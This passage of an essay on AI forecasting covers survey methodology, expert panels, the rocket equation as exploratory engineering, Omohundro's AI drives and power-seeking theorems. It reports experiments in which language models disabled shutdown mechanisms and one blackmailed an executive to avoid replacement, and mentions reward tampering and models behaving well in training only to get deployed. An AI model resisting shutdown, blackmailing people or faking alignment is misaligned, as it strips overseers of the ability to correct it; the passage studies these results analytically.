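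Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. Half the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of a milestone. The others gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For machines that can do every task, answers to the first version implied a 50 percent chance within 17 years, while answers to the second implied a 50 percent chance within 34. The 17-year figure falls within the range of 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and colleagues found so common in older predictions.

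The 2026 medians apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave that an 80 percent chance. Combining the experts' answers gives roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and an even chance by the late 2050s. The panel also had to predict when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as when it will exist. A discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that readers had previously objected to a similar question and that the institute revised its report in response.

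The panel's median date is three years later than the 2023 survey's, even before allowing for the chance that AGI never arrives this century. This is surprising because the panel was forecasting an easier target, with no physical work and a generous cost limit, and answered two and a half years after the survey, following a great deal of progress. Who answers and how the question is asked seem to matter more than the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s.

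Experts on the panel also disagree with one another. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from differences between experts. A median of 2050 therefore summarizes many different views and doesn't show that experts agree on that date.

Researchers' shorter-term forecasts have a mixed record. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that in 2022 they did not expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027, but it could certainly do so by 2024. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a best-selling novel about twenty years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, but by November 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Some of their earlier forecasts, however, had been too optimistic. Researchers moved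 their dates later for 15 of the 18 tasks in both the 2016 and subsequent surveys.

People who expect AGI early have done well on at least some recent forecasting questions. Half the respondents in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Those forecasts covered a single year, so their accuracy is weak evidence about predictions for 2040.

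### Whether respondents allow for new designs

The questions about dates don't specify a design, unlike the AAAI survey's question about scaling up current approaches. But the wording of the questions doesn't show what design respondents had in mind when they answered.

Between 2016 and 2022, the median date that survey respondents gave for machines that can do every task moved only from 2061 to 2060. After ChatGPT appeared, it moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year. Many respondents were probably reasoning from systems they had seen working, and revised their dates when they saw a better one. A forecaster who had expected a new kind of system at some unknown time could also reasonably choose an earlier date when it arrived, but transformers dated from 2017 and GPT-3 from 2020, and neither had moved the median much.

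The expert panel's written explanations are more direct evidence. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median estimates of 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Experts with high estimates mostly thought better LLMs would be enough, especially with tools such as Lean and help from mathematicians. Those with low estimates often argued that LLMs only match patterns and that AI would need "entirely new architectures".

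The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about fourteen months later, from an LLM working with Lean and a mathematician's guidance. The sceptics had allowed for new designs, but expected a long wait because they thought one was needed. The optimists had extrapolated from the existing design and were right. Some of the figures were low partly because a solver must wait at least two years after publication for the prize, which several panelists thought ruled out the early dates. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. Even so, the case counts against the idea that forecasters go wrong mainly by assuming that today's design will continue, since they can also underestimate how far people can extend it.

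### Laws that apply to every rocket

A few forecasts of technology have needed neither a survey nor a track record. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket can reach. When a rocket throws a little of its mass backwards, momentum is conserved, so the rocket gains speed in proportion to the exhaust speed and to the share of its mass that it threw away. Adding up these gains until the propellant is gone gives:

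Δ*v* = *v*<sub>e</sub> × ln(*m*<sub>0</sub> / *m*<sub>1</sub>)

Here Δ*v* is the total gain in speed, *v*<sub>e</sub> is the exhaust speed, *m*<sub>0</sub> is the mass at launch, and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the mass when the propellant has run out. Reaching low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including what a rocket loses to gravity and air resistance. Engines that burn hydrogen with oxygen have an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. The ratio of the two masses must then be:

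*m*<sub>0</sub> / *m*<sub>1</sub> = e<sup>9.4/4.4</sup> ≈ 8.5

About 88 percent of the mass on the launch pad must therefore be propellant, whatever the rocket's shape or type of pump. Engineers can make this easier by dropping empty tanks on the way up. With two equal stages, each needs a ratio of only about 2.9, because 2.9 × 2.9 is roughly 8.5. But the equation still applies as long as the rocket carries everything it throws out.

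The equation also shows how to judge a technical objection. Gunpowder rockets have an exhaust speed of roughly 1 km/s, which would require a ratio of about 12,000. A critic in 1903 who said that rockets of the day could not reach orbit would have been right, but the equation shows that the objection applied only to rockets with slow exhaust and that faster exhaust would remove it. The equation did not show when anyone would build a suitable engine, and the first satellite flew 54 years later.

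Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, called this kind of reasoning exploratory engineering. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he used established physics to analyse machines that would build products with atomic precision. The method favours designs that are easy to analyse over those that would perform best, and leaves wide margins for error. It aims to establish the minimum that is possible, not to predict what people will build or when. But the chemist Richard Smalley disputed that chemistry would allow such control over individual atoms, and three decades after the book, nobody had built the factories Drexler described.

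In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard proposed extending the method to AI in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*. One of their starting points was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that always chooses the best action. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had argued in 2011 that a reward-seeking agent of this kind would tamper with its own inputs if it could, because feeding itself a high reward is easier than earning one. Hibbard suggested defining the agent's goal in terms of its model of the outside world instead of the signals it receives. Researchers could study both the problem and the proposed fix before anyone knew how to build such an agent.

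But AI has far fewer settled laws than rocketry. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of conservation of energy, which predicts that no perpetual motion machine will ever work, whatever its design. Equally broad laws apply to AI, such as those on the energy cost of computation and the theorems about what computers cannot compute. But human brains already work within the laws of physics, so those limits don't rule out human-level AI or help predict when it will arrive. AI has no equation that relates something engineers choose, like a rocket's exhaust speed, to how a system will behave. AIXI can't run on any real computer, and nobody knows how closely a trained network resembles it.

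### AI drives

Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) is the best-known attempt to find a law of behaviour for AI. He argued that certain tendencies would appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" unless designers counteracted them. A system with almost any goal has reasons to protect itself, to keep its goal from changing, to improve its own abilities and to acquire resources. Even a robot whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then win fewer games.

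The weak version of this claim is that some advanced system could behave this way, and the strong version is that most would, whatever their design. Armstrong and colleagues judged in 2014 that Omohundro's paper worked much better as a warning about what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. They also found it useful as a simplified model for others to build on.

A small example shows where the "most" comes from. Suppose that an agent can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we assign the agent a value for each of the ten outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be the best. The agent then does best by staying on for nine out of ten possible goals. With *k* outcomes available to an agent that stays on, the share is:

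*k* / (*k* + 1)

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a far more general result of this type in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). The result depends on how one counts goals, and it assumes the agent chooses perfectly. Developers don't draw goals at random, and they can train a system to accept being switched off. Turner has since warned against treating the theorem as a forecast of what training will produce.

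Experiments in 2025 tested the weak claim. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave LLMs simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the task, despite instructions not to interfere. In some versions of the test, a model did so up to 97 percent of the time. The rate depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the test and found that resistance disappeared when they stated clearly that allowing shutdown took priority over the task.

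Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies. In one scenario, an AI that handled email learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. In 96 percent of trials, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement. A variant asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the trials where it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

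These results establish the weak claim for self-protection, at least in artificial settings, and they came earlier than many researchers seem to have expected. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait the median respondent rated below even odds. Resisting shutdown is not quite the same as attaining power, but Omohundro's argument gives the same reason to expect both.

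The strong claim needs evidence from more than one design, and these experiments all used LLMs. LLMs learn from human writing, including many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A model that resists shutdown may be pursuing its task, as Omohundro would predict, or imitating those stories. The tendency will probably appear in later designs that work towards goals if it comes from pursuing a task, but it could disappear when another design replaces LLMs if it comes from imitation. A system that resisted shutdown without ever having learned from human text would be much better evidence for the strong claim. The behaviour also changes a lot with instructions. This doesn't refute Omohundro, who allowed that the tendency could be counteracted, but it suggests that an argument about all designs is a poor guide to how often a particular one will misbehave.

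### Steinhardt's three comparisons

In *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts from early 2022, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued that forecasters should compare future AI with current systems, with humans, and with the idealised agents of thought experiments. Larger models often gain abilities that smaller ones lack, so he thought machine learning researchers relied too heavily on current systems. But he also thought findings about current systems carry over to later ones more often than philosophers tend to assume.

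In *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2025) listed the limitations of AI as of September 2025, including unreliability, poor adaptability and a low capacity for original insight. They attributed much of the progress on such limitations to greater computing power and expected that trend to continue. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that the trend was a better guide to later AI than the list of limitations.

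Comparing machines with humans can reveal abilities that are possible but that machines still lack. This comparison led Steinhardt to expect that later systems would use outside tools, learn efficiently from a few examples and plan further ahead, none of which the models of 2022 did well. But machines also differ from people in important ways. For example, a company can copy a trained model thousands of times. Thought experiments can suggest behaviour that neither current systems nor people have shown, such as behaving well in training only so that developers will deploy the system. They leave out most practical details, so they are more useful for raising possibilities than for estimating the likelihood of each one.

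Steinhardt's proposal leaves the weights to judgement, but a forecaster can base them on how far ahead they are forecasting. In the earlier illustrative calculation, today's design had an 82 percent chance of still leading after three years and a 14 percent chance after thirty. Someone who accepted those numbers would rely mostly on current systems for a forecast about 2029, and much more on humans and general arguments for one about 2056.

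Patel's objection that AI systems can't learn on the job shows how the comparisons can work together. Current systems work around this limitation by keeping notes, which suggests partial solutions in the next few years. People learn on the job, so the objection should count for little in a forecast for 2056 unless it applies to every design. Omohundro's argument adds a complication the other two comparisons would miss. An AI that keeps learning can also change its goals, and if it has reasons to protect its existing goals, developers may find it harder to correct than a model that forgets everything at the end of a session.
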